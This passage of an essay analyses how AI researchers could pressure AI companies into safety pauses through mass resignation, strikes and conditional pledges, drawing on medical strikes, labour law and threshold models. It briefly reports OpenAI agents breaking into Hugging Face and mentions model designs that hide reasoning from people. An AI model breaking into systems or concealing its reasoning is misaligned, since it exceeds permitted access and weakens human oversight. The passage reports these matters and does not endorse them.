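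In Europe, the fixed date gave both sides a reason to finish negotiating, but it also gave employers time to prepare. *Threat of mass resignation as a window of opportunity* (2011) analysed videotapes of 24 management meetings at a Finnish hospital where up to half of the nurses in some critical units planned to leave. Managers discussed taking in some psychiatric patients from a neighbouring district, moving staff out of clinics with few resignations, and giving more work to practical nurses, who have less training. They had avoided such radical changes before the threat. An AI company with two weeks' notice could likewise move engineers onto its most important training run and cancel less important projects. A longer notice period gives negotiators more time, but it may also reduce L, the employer's loss if the staff leave.

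Jobs abroad made the threats easier to believe. One of the Czech doctors told the BBC that he had savings for a month or two and was already applying to companies that place doctors in Ireland and Britain. Germany and Austria opened their labour markets to Slovaks in May 2011, just as the Slovak campaign was starting. The Czech government may still have been right that few doctors would emigrate. Tempus Medicorum (2011), the Czech Medical Chamber's journal, wrote afterwards that the campaign had never aimed to drive doctors abroad. But a surgeon who resigned on 1 March and stayed at home would still have been unavailable to operate.

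It also helped that the governments could afford what the doctors and nurses wanted, though ministers did not always admit it. Slovakia's prime minister, Iveta Radičová, agreed that doctors' pay was inadequate but said Europe's debt crisis prevented her from offering more, according to HuffPost. The gap between €300 and €700 a month, for about 7,000 doctors, was roughly €34 million a year before payroll taxes. Within a week, her government had promised the 40% rise. An AI company that says it can't afford a three-month pause may also be wrong, or may be bargaining.

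Pay and the length of a pause are both easy to compromise on. If staff want a six-month pause and managers offer two months, they can settle on four. Korea's government also tried to compromise, by reducing the number of extra medical students, but many trainee doctors opposed any large increase.

Four cases can't show which of these conditions mattered most. Korea differed from the others in several ways at once, the Slovak union was imitating the Czech one, and a threat that collapses early gets less attention than one that nearly closes a country's operating theatres. Szabó describes a fifth case that fits the European pattern. A 2011 resignation campaign by junior doctors in Hungary won some of them one-off raises of up to 20%, and he concludes that a credible threat can succeed without any disruption to patients.

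Health workers sometimes had to renew the pressure after winning. Czech health unions soon had to demand that Heger keep the promises in his agreement. In 2022 more than 2,000 Slovak doctors, about a quarter of those in hospitals, again filed resignation notices, which would start taking effect on 1 December (Hornak, 2022, *More than 2,000 doctors in Slovakia are threatening to resign*). Finnish nurses prepared another mass resignation the same year but called it off in October after winning pay rises of at least 17.3% over five years (Jokinen, 2022, *Nurses' unions accept the new pay deal*). They could threaten to resign again because the earlier threat had succeeded and they still had jobs to quit. AI researchers who won a pause would also keep their leverage, provided that most of them stayed.

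### Why leaving a hospital differs from leaving an AI company

A Czech surgeon who moved to Munich would have treated patients there, but Prague would still have had one surgeon fewer, and its voters would have blamed their own government. As Szabó puts it, care can't be stored or transported. Austria could take some Slovak patients, but someone with a burst appendix in eastern Slovakia needs a surgeon nearby.

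An AI researcher who moves to a rival can carry on with the same work, and the rival can sell the resulting model to her old employer's customers. Her move hurts her old employer, perhaps badly, so threatening to quit may still work. But if the employer refuses her demands and she leaves, hardly anyone outside the company suffers, so the public has little reason to press for a settlement.

The medical cases are therefore a better guide to whether an employer will give in than to what happens if it doesn't. The doctors threatened harm that most of them did not want, as a way to get better pay or more staff. Researchers who want AI to slow down would be glad if their resignations slowed it, but displacement would cancel most of that effect.

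A pause is also a different sort of demand from a pay rise. A government can pay its doctors more and still run its hospitals as planned, whereas a pause interrupts an AI company's central work. South Korea is the closest of the four cases, because the trainees opposed a policy the government thought necessary. The education minister insisted that medical schools should still admit more students even while offering to withdraw the expansion, according to Times Higher Education's *Korea offers to revoke medical school expansion to end strike*.

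Staff can sometimes change a policy quickly, as Slovak doctors did when parliament halted the hospital conversions. But the doctors made that demand alongside a pay claim, the country's surgeons supported it, and the government could drop the conversions without closing a ward. The Korean trainees needed more than a year to get the expansion withdrawn. In that time an AI company's rivals could release several new models, perhaps trained with help from some of the researchers who had resigned.

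## Choosing between resigning, striking and refusing tasks

Hospital doctors often resign together because the law makes it hard for them to strike. AI researchers face no such special limits, so the three hundred letter-writers could instead strike, stopping work while keeping their jobs. They could also all take leave in the same fortnight, or keep working but refuse one task, such as preparing the training run they object to.

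A strike slows a company gradually. On the earlier assumption of a thousand equally productive researchers, three hundred strikers would set the company back about 0.3 months for each month they were out, so they would need 20 months to delay it as much as a six-month pause. But if the strikers include the people who keep the training run going, the company may lose nearly a month of progress for every month of the strike. And since strikers don't take their work to a rival, each month the run is idle is a month's pause at that company.

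Strikers, unlike people who can only quit, can also divide their threat into small steps, as Schelling recommended. They can walk out for a day over a small breach and for a month over a serious one.

Taking leave disrupts the employer's work much less. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind in London, staged what she called a personal sick-out in April 2026, the day after Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon. HR NEWS reports that she used sick leave and holiday to stop working, and that she later resigned, saying staff should have gone on strike. If 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers took ten working days off together, the company would lose the equivalent of three days' work by its whole research staff.

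Some of Liguori's colleagues have discussed a "research strike", which Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* describes as refusing work expected to significantly improve core products such as the Gemini assistant. This targets the work that staff object to and lets safety research continue. But managers can give the refused work to someone else, and staff may disagree about which improvements are significant.

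| Form of refusal | Loss to the employer | Can staff reverse it? | Does the work move to a rival? | Protection in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resigning | Large and lasting | Only if the employer rehires them | Often | Little once they have left |
| Striking | Grows with time | Yes, unless the employer has filled their jobs | Not while they stay on strike | Good if the dispute is about working conditions |
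| Taking leave together | Small | Yes | No | Uncertain, and weak if they falsely claim to be ill |
| Refusing particular tasks | Depends on the task | Yes | No | Usually none |

### American law on acting together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers most private employers. Section 7 gives employees the right to form unions, bargain collectively and engage in "other concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". Concerted activity means two or more employees acting together over their working conditions, with or without a union. Section 8 forbids employers to punish employees for using these rights.

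In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven workers walked out of a Baltimore machine shop on a bitterly cold day after the furnace broke. They had no union and made no formal demand before leaving. The company fired them for leaving without permission. The Supreme Court upheld an order from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, to take them back with back pay. The Court did not consider whether walking out was a wise response to the cold. Researchers could therefore strike over their own working conditions without first winning a union election or hiring a negotiator.

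An employer can still fill strikers' jobs. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court ruled against a telegraph company that had refused to take back five strikers because they had been active in the union. But it also said that an employer may replace strikers to keep the business running, and need not dismiss the replacements when the strike ends. Under a later National Labor Relations Board ruling, *Laidlaw* (1968), replaced strikers who offer to return have a claim on suitable vacancies as they arise. An employer can't permanently replace people who strike over its own violations of the National Labor Relations Act.

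Staff who refuse only some of their work have less legal protection than staff who walk out. A federal appeals court held in *NLRB v. Montgomery Ward* (1946) that employees could not stay at work, draw their pay and choose which assignments to perform. The Board has also denied protection to planned series of short strikes, which makes Schelling's small steps legally risky. California law forbids employers from punishing someone for refusing to take part in something illegal, but training a very capable model usually isn't illegal.

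Supervisors have no rights under section 7. Since 1947 the Act has excluded anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to exercise certain other powers over them. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974) the Supreme Court also excluded managers who make and carry out company policy. Job titles don't decide who is excluded, and a senior researcher who works alone may well count as an employee. But someone who assigns forty people to a training run probably doesn't, so the company could fire some of the signatories it most needs without breaking this law.

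### Is AI risk a working condition?

The Baltimore machinists were complaining about the cold where they worked, whereas the letter-writers want outsiders to test a model because it might hurt people all over the world. It is much less clear that the letter-writers' demand falls under "mutual aid or protection".

In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected workers who wanted to hand out a newsletter on political questions, including the minimum wage. Employees may therefore pursue their interests *as employees* outside their own company, but the Court added that some causes are too remotely connected with those interests to qualify. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board denied protection to two nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home to a state hotline, because they had acted for the patients' comfort rather than their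 own. A researcher who complains about what her employer's model may do to the public looks more like those nurses than like employees protesting their own working conditions.

Staff might be able to present their demand as a workplace issue. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, points out that many safety issues are also workplace issues, such as whistleblower protection and the staffing of safety teams. He also suggests organising around self-improving AI, which would automate researchers' jobs. This might work because job losses are a traditional subject for labour action, but a company could satisfy a demand about jobs with severance pay and keep training its models.

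Researchers who stop work over extinction risk probably can't claim legal protection on the grounds that their working conditions are dangerous, as Alexander concedes. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 protects people who stop work in good faith because of abnormally dangerous conditions at their place of employment, but a model that endangers everyone does not make the office more dangerous than anywhere else.

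Even an officially recognised union might not be able to make the company negotiate over a pause. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning contractor ended its work at a nursing home and dismissed the staff there. The Supreme Court held that the contractor had to bargain over the effects on those workers, but not over the decision to end the work. An AI company would surely argue that whether to train a model is the same sort of decision.

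If a strike over AI risk falls outside section 7, researchers can still stop work, but the company can fire them for it. The company probably couldn't get a federal court to order them back to work. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 bars most injunctions against strikes, and in 1982 the Supreme Court applied the act to Florida dockworkers who had refused to load cargo for the Soviet Union because of the invasion of Afghanistan.

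### Why people who quit lose most of this protection

A joint letter threatening to resign over working conditions is probably concerted activity while its signers are still employed. If they then resign, the company hasn't fired them, and the Board's usual remedy of reinstatement with back pay is little help. Employees whose employer unlawfully drove them out are an exception, but a refusal to pause would hardly count as driving them out.

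The Act treats strikers as employees during the dispute until they find regular and substantially equivalent work elsewhere. A striker who accepts such a job at a rival loses this protection. If the three hundred mainly want legal cover, they would do better to write "we will stop work until" than "we will resign unless", and to tie the demand to their own working conditions. They would give up some leverage, since managers can wait for strikers to come back.

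### Britain and the DeepMind union drive

British law gives partial refusals more protection if a union organises them. The union must ballot its members and notify the employer, and the action must be part of a trade dispute, meaning one wholly or mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. The law then protects staff who take part from dismissal, whether they strike or refuse only some duties. They may still lose all their pay. In 1989 the Court of Appeal let a London council pay nothing to a housing officer who had done all his work except answer councillors' enquiries.

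The difficulty is again that the demands are political. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup Final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked the action because it was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that the result might have differed if the staff had first asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts. A judge in the House of Lords rejected that approach in 1982, saying that a union can't turn a dispute unrelated to employment into an employment dispute by demanding that the employer add terms about it to contracts.

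This matters for Google DeepMind, where staff have sought recognition for two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, since 2025. Their main complaint is about military contracts, not the pace of AI. They want an end to those contracts, an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. The right to refuse is close to the clause Denning had in mind, and a court might accept a dispute over it more readily than one over which customers Google serves.

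In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind voted to seek recognition. Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionise", according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. Both statements were true, because only existing members had voted. tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu* reported that the company refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service.

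Staff came to believe management was not taking the talks seriously. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a recognition ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. By December the organisers expected a vote soon among about 1,200 people in London. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) described the managers as reluctant to push too hard against them.

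DeepMind also argues that the unions could negotiate only over matters like hours and holiday pay. This is largely right under the statutory procedure, which requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree on more. The unions could therefore win the ballot without gaining any right to negotiate over military work, let alone a pause. They could still ballot members for a strike, which British unions can do with or without recognition.

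The organisers might also lose the vote. Staff at the games company Rockstar voted 75.3% to 24.7% against union recognition in November 2026, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Organisers can't reliably predict how a whole workforce will vote from the views of existing members, who are mostly sympathetic.

DeepMind staff who resign may be less free to speak than those who stay would expect. Some British contracts barred them for life from criticising Google. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reported that after Liguori's public resignation in October, an executive said the company would not enforce the clause against leavers, and Google dropped the lifelong part for new hires. British law already voids such clauses where they would stop a worker from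 making a protected whistleblowing disclosure, but ordinary criticism of an employer doesn't always qualify.

### The case for organising across companies

Staff at American companies have begun to organise less formally. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The coalition aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Mishkin urged employees who stayed to think about how to use their leverage.

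In November, Alexander argued that AI researchers should organise, though not necessarily as an official union. He thinks two employees behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough for the law on concerted activity to protect them. That is roughly correct if neither is a supervisor and their cause concerns working conditions. Where the law doesn't protect them, he relies on the scarcity of good researchers to do so.

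A company probably wouldn't fire a dozen indispensable researchers who walked out together. The first few organisers have less protection, because they have to recruit the others while they are still easy to fire. The legal remedy is also slow. Google fired about 28 American employees in April 2024 after sit-ins over an Israeli government contract, and activists put the eventual total at about 50. The workers complained to the Labor Board that month, and HR NEWS found no publicly reported outcome two and a half years later, by which time a company could have trained several models.

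Alexander's other proposal addresses competition between companies. Suppose OpenAI's managers order researchers to build a looped transformer, a design that may do more of its reasoning internally, where people can't read it. The managers argue that if OpenAI doesn't build one, Anthropic will. The researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to promise to strike if Anthropic tried to build one, so that neither company would need to fear the other doing so. As Alexander says, Meta or DeepSeek could still build one, so the deal would work mainly as a model for wider rules.

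He thinks staff can make such deals more safely than their employers can. Competitors who agree to hold back their products run a serious risk under the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. The Irish Times' sources said fear of antitrust trouble was one obstacle to a joint slowdown. A good motive may not help. An engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to prevent unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected the defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Limiting the agreement to research instead of prices does not help much either. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled.

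Workers have an antitrust exemption that companies lack. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that human labour is not an article of commerce, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941) that a union is exempt while it acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups. So Alexander is right about ordinary labour agreements. But in *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), an electricians' union lost the exemption because it had joined with local employers to shut out competing equipment. If Altman and Amodei quietly encouraged their employees to make the deal, the arrangement would start to resemble that case. Alexander admits that this may put his example on the border of legality.

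A deal made only by staff has a further problem, because the exemption exists to let workers pursue their interests as workers. Two unions that agree to resist automation of their jobs have a plausible claim to it, but the claim is weaker for two groups that agree which model designs their companies may build. The doubt about working conditions therefore also applies here. Alexander expects any penalties to be light and slow, which seems optimistic, since anyone harmed in their business by an unlawful agreement can sue for three times the damage.

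### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR while it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni had been promoting an agreement between companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, a goal much like the one in Alexander's example.

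Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the firings. OpenAI began looking for a leak after The Information reported on the design of its Astra model. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later, the company called them to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

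OpenAI said the employees it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. They deny leaking anything. Korbak said the company gave his communication with METR as the reason for firing him, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of reading an executive's email, using access she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier. OpenAI replied that the access itself was not the problem, and that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

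On 8 October the three published a letter asking OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors and to keep its models' reasoning visible. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that a research leader told staff the company "strongly agreed" with these recommendations. OpenAI later said it had run a pilot that placed researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of what METR could report. By November, Alexander thought the accusations seemed false. He may be right, but outsiders can check little because OpenAI did not publicly identify the information at issue.

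The dismissals do not show that OpenAI fires people for organising. The three researchers were not planning a strike, and a company has to be able to dismiss employees who leak its secrets. But they lost their jobs even though they were well known and worked in a field where talent is scarce. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. If so, the dismissals have made it harder to start another joint letter, whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

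Alexander's two-company deal could also expose staff to dismissal. To agree limits on a new design, they would have to discuss unreleased work with a rival's employees, probably on private phones, and the company could then fire them for mishandling information. In American labour cases where the employer's motive is disputed, the employer can win by proving that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Organisers would be safer with a demand that doesn't involve sharing secrets, such as a date by which the company must let in the outside evaluators it has already promised.

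## Getting enough researchers to commit at once

Once organisers have settled on a demand, they need enough researchers to commit to it. Many researchers might be willing to stop work alongside two hundred colleagues but not alongside five. If they all wait for others to act first, nobody stops, and managers may conclude that nobody wanted to.

### Why willing people wait

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person will join them. At that point, joining starts to do the person more good than harm. Granovetter wrote mostly about riots, where a bigger crowd makes arrest less likely, but the idea also fits strikes. The first strikers take the greatest risk, so he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. At an AI company, a researcher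 on a work visa probably has a higher threshold than a citizen with savings.

In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people in a square will join a riot once they see a certain number of others rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person with threshold 2 then sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters, so only one person would riot.

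The same reasoning works for any group. Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r is acting now, the share acting in the next round is

r(next) = F(r(now))

and the numbers stop growing once F(r) equals r. In the second crowd this happens at 1%, because only the window-breaker has a threshold of 1% or less. Yet the two crowds are almost identical, and Granovetter warned against guessing what people want from what the group ends up doing. A quiet laboratory may be full of people who would walk out if somebody else went first.

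*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes an extreme case in which everyone has a threshold of 1, meaning that each person will act once one other person has. Everyone is eager to act, but nobody does because nobody will go first. The paper also simulates people who follow their thresholds only approximately, sometimes joining a little earlier or later than their thresholds dictate. A small amount of this randomness often restarted a stalled movement, particularly in large groups. However, the simulated people could also stop after joining, whereas a researcher who resigns on impulse may not get her job back. People are therefore probably less likely to join early by chance when joining means resigning than when it means a milder kind of protest.

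Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may have been such an accident, prompting others to criticise the industry publicly. "It's what we've all been saying," one of his colleagues wrote in a group chat, according to The Irish Times. Within days, Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind had publicly voiced their own fears. People give up much less by criticising the industry than by leaving it, so their thresholds for speaking up are presumably lower.

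### Conditional pledges and refund bonuses

A conditional pledge is a promise to act that binds only once a set number of others, called the trigger, have made it. In the stalled crowd, a pledge among three people would be enough. The window-breaker and the two people with threshold 2 each promise to act if the other two make the same promise. The person with threshold 3 then joins, and everyone else follows.

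A pledge needs more signatories when few researchers would resign alone and the rest would resign only alongside many colleagues. Perhaps ten of the three hundred letter-writers would resign alone, and the other 290 would resign only if at least a hundred colleagues did too. Without a pledge, only the ten leave, which rids the company of its most determined critics. If a pledge takes effect only once 150 people have signed, all three hundred can sign safely, because nobody has to leave until at least 149 others have promised to do the same.

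Economists know this problem from public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to pay for them. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A resident who helps gains 900 if the others help too, but loses 100 if too few turn up to finish it. If she stays at home while the others build it, she gains 950. She may therefore stay at home because she fears her work will be wasted, or because she hopes to benefit without helping.

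The mayor can deal with the first problem by announcing that work will start only if enough people come. Tabarrok calls this an assurance contract, and a conditional pledge to stop work is one too. Such a contract doesn't prevent free riding. The mayor could prevent it by requiring every resident to agree, but then one refusal would stop the project, and anyone who expected a refusal would have no reason to walk to the town hall.

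Tabarrok proposes paying the people who agreed if the project fails, which he calls a dominant assurance contract. *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) gives his simplest example. A project costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. An entrepreneur offers to build it if all ten pay $80, and to give everyone who agreed a $5 bonus if anyone refuses. Each person does better by agreeing, whatever they expect the others to do, because they earn $5 if someone else refuses and get something worth $100 for $80 if everyone else agrees.

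Tabarrok reports in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses have worked in laboratory experiments he ran with two other economists. The bonuses do not guarantee success when people value a project differently and keep their valuations to themselves. In one such case in his 1998 paper, the project goes ahead only half the time.

A charity could offer researchers a similar bonus, such as $1,000 each if too few people sign a pledge to quit. That might make up for some of the risk of signing. But Tabarrok's entrepreneur collects $80 from everyone when the project succeeds, while nobody can make the signers of this pledge quit. A researcher who didn't intend to quit could sign, take the $1,000 if the pledge failed and break her promise if it succeeded. Managers would know this and take the signatures less seriously.

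### The pledge proposed in May 2026

The May 2026 post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, on the forum LessWrong, proposed a conditional pledge for the whole industry. The idea came partly from biologists who had agreed not to create mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

The first step would be a survey asking employees of frontier developers whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what was stopping them. Each signer would promise to stop working on "AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier developer signed. The author left both numbers open. Signers could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or keep coming in but work only on safety.

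The author's provisional list of companies was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the organisers would keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. Until then, a website would show a running total of signers for each company under a label such as "Org. A", so that signers could see how close the pledge was to taking effect and plan for it. Managers could watch the same totals and prepare too, as the managers of the Finnish hospital did.

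The author expected recruiting signers to be difficult. The author knew of no risk-free way for organisers to reach enough employees and confirm where they worked without alerting their employers. The survey would probably need ethical review, and therefore a university or similar partner. Signers might lose their jobs, and some could not afford months without pay. By the author's reading of one study, about two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, so many may depend on visas. Researchers in China might also attract their government's attention. Some people who fear AI in general think their own work is harmless, or that the benefits justify the risk.

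One commenter wondered whether progress depends more on computers and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little, and wanted signers to promise to work on safety. The commenter also estimated that the companies they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long stoppage would need xAI's staff to join too. The author replied that developers still need their researchers, but agreed that researchers may not have much time left to make a major difference.

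The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone willing to lead it. Nobody seems to have published such a survey or opened such a website since, though organisers might have reason to work quietly.

The author argues that even a pledge that never took effect would be useful, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and therefore that the industry can't regulate itself. This seems optimistic, since a company could just as easily cite the low number of signatures as proof that its researchers are not very worried.

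The proposal also contains no demand. Once enough people have signed, they stop work for K months whatever their employers do, so managers can't prevent the stoppage by agreeing to a pause. Organisers would have to add a second condition to turn the pledge into a threat. For example, the pledge might take effect only if a company started its next training run before outside testers had cleared the last model. A similar condition could protect a pause a company had already announced, since signers would stop work only if managers broke it.

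### When the trigger is reached

Nobody can make the signers keep their word. Suppose the pledge takes effect at 300 signatures, and each signer is willing to leave only if at least 250 people go. If 60 signers back out, only 240 are left, and any who expect this will stay too. The organisers therefore need more signatures than the minimum. If they expect a third of the signers to drop out, they should wait for 400, which would leave about 267 people.

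But a margin makes free riding easier. Tabarrok shows that the temptation to free ride disappears when each person knows the project will fail without her. With 400 signatures and only 250 people needed, hardly anyone is essential, so a signer can keep working and still benefit from whatever safety the stoppage brings.

She may also get promoted, because many of her competitors for senior jobs are away. Some current and former researchers say that AI companies already celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution, according to The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*. A signer who did walk out might return after K months to find someone else running her project.

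Organisers could make it harder to back out. Signers could leave their resignation notices with a lawyer, as the Slovak doctors did with their union, and the lawyer would send them all on the same day. Or each signer could put down a deposit of, say, $20,000 and lose it if they didn't quit, much like the bet Schelling's house buyer made. Bluffers would be less willing to pay, so managers would have more reason to believe those who did, but the deposit would also put off some sincere people.

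Verifying who has signed is also difficult. Without checks, pranksters could fill the list with invented employees. Organizers could send a link to each person's work email, but the employer controls that account. Scott Alexander notes in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* that companies hunting for a leaker look at how often each employee opened the leaked document, so they could presumably also find messages from a pledge website. Colleagues could vouch for one another in person, which is safer but slow.

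Secrecy protects signers while they are few and easy to fire, which matters because the law may not protect them. It also weakens the threat, because a manager who sees only that "Org. B" has 98 signers can't tell whether they work for her, let alone whether any of them is in charge of a training run.

Requiring N signers at every company gives each workforce a veto. If six companies have 200 signers each and the seventh has none, the pledge doesn't take effect. Organisers could drop the seventh company from the list, but it would then keep training, and the stoppage could delay the frontier by no more than the time that company lags behind the leader. Even a pledge covering all seven would leave out start-ups such as Thinking Machines.

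### A promise not to join a rival

Signers of the May pledge could not spend their K months building models for a competitor, because they would have promised to leave that work altogether. Researchers who make an ordinary threat to resign could still join a rival. If the three hundred also promised not to do so for six months, their employer would have less to fear. In the earlier hypothetical example, rivals' gains from hiring the researchers who left accounted for three of the nine months in L, so L would fall to six.

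The promise would have the opposite effect on the industry as a whole. If the employer refused, every frontier developer would lose the researchers' work for six months, rather than for the few weeks it takes to change jobs. A researcher who wants to slow AI would therefore have a better reason to carry out her threat to quit.

Fewer researchers would sign if the pledge also barred them from joining another leading AI company, because having that option makes quitting bearable. A Meta research scientist on median pay would lose about $200,000 in six months without work, not counting any lost shares. A researcher on an H-1B visa would usually have 60 days to find a sponsor outside the leading AI companies. Some safety researchers would also object, because they might do useful work at a more cautious rival. Organisers could allow for this by ruling out only work on capabilities, as the May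 proposal does, but outsiders would find that harder to check.

A smaller group that promises not to join rivals might still slow AI more than a larger group that makes no promise. Suppose 176 of the 300 researchers leave without making the promise, and nine in ten of them join rivals. Frontier labs then lose the work of about 18 people. If requiring the promise cuts the number of signers to 120 and half of them leave, the labs lose the work of 60. Supporting all 60 for six months, at $100,000 each for the whole period, would cost a fund $6 million, which a single wealthy donor could afford.

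California courts probably wouldn't enforce the promise, because the state's law is hostile to agreements that keep people out of a job. The promise would have to depend on the signers wanting to keep one another's respect. That might work reasonably well if their names were public, since a well-known researcher can't easily hide a new job at Meta.

### "Pacing the Frontier" as a measure of support

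The July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier" is the best public evidence of how many AI employees want at least the option of a slowdown. Its signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They ask only for work on the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, not for a slowdown now.

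*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the petition's list of signers, shows 1,134 names on 28 July, the day the petition appeared. The programmer Simon Willison reported a total of 1,324 in early August. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening that compares each company's signatures with its number of employees on LinkedIn.

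| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are rough because some of the Google signers work outside DeepMind, and the signers include a recruiter and an account executive as well as researchers. Support seems to have been stronger among senior staff, whose departure would hurt a company most. Mowshowitz thought that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed. They included Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, and Jason Teplitz, the pretraining systems lead at OpenAI.

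But signing required very little sacrifice, and nobody had to give up any pay. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, so most signers were agreeing with their own bosses. The total includes Amodei, who would be the target of any resignation threat at Anthropic.

The wording also helped. Mowshowitz praised the drafters for asking only for preparation, writing about "pacing" instead of a pause, and not stating the full extent of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, disliked the vagueness. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of their test environments, while signers meant human extinction. Mowshowitz thought wide support was worth the ambiguity. He may be right about the politics, but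 the ambiguity makes it hard to tell from a signature what the signer would do.

The signers' comments vary widely. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. A letter in which researchers threaten to quit unless training stops would probably appeal to only some of these people.

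As of 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 signers (nearly a quarter) were anonymous. Some may have signed before they knew that their employer approved, or may have wanted to avoid attention. They would presumably be more reluctant to join a pledge that published their names and required them to stop work. By September, some AI workers were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, according to The Irish Times.

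The total is also not an upper limit on how many researchers would resign, because someone who distrusts the US government might refuse to sign the petition but still be ready to quit. At least three of the signers, Jacob Coxon, Josh Engels and Sofia Liguori, had left their companies by the end of October.

The petition is a rough test of the May proposal, and the result is discouraging. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing from the signatures. If its staff would not sign a mild request that two of its rivals had endorsed, N of them are unlikely to promise to stop work, and the pledge would not take effect without them.

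Jeff Klingner, a Google software engineer who signed the petition, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at companies in both China and the United States can see that the others also want to slow down. The petition partly achieved this. An Anthropic employee could see that more than five hundred of her colleagues wanted the option of a slowdown, but she didn't know how many of them would quit with her.

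## The departures from OpenAI that founded Anthropic

Researchers who can't persuade hundreds of colleagues to act together can still leave in a small group and start their own company. The best-known group to do so left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. They wanted to build AI more safely, under leaders they trusted. Anthropic now competes with OpenAI to build the most capable model, and people who worry about AI still disagree about whether the group's exit made things better or worse.

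### Who left and why

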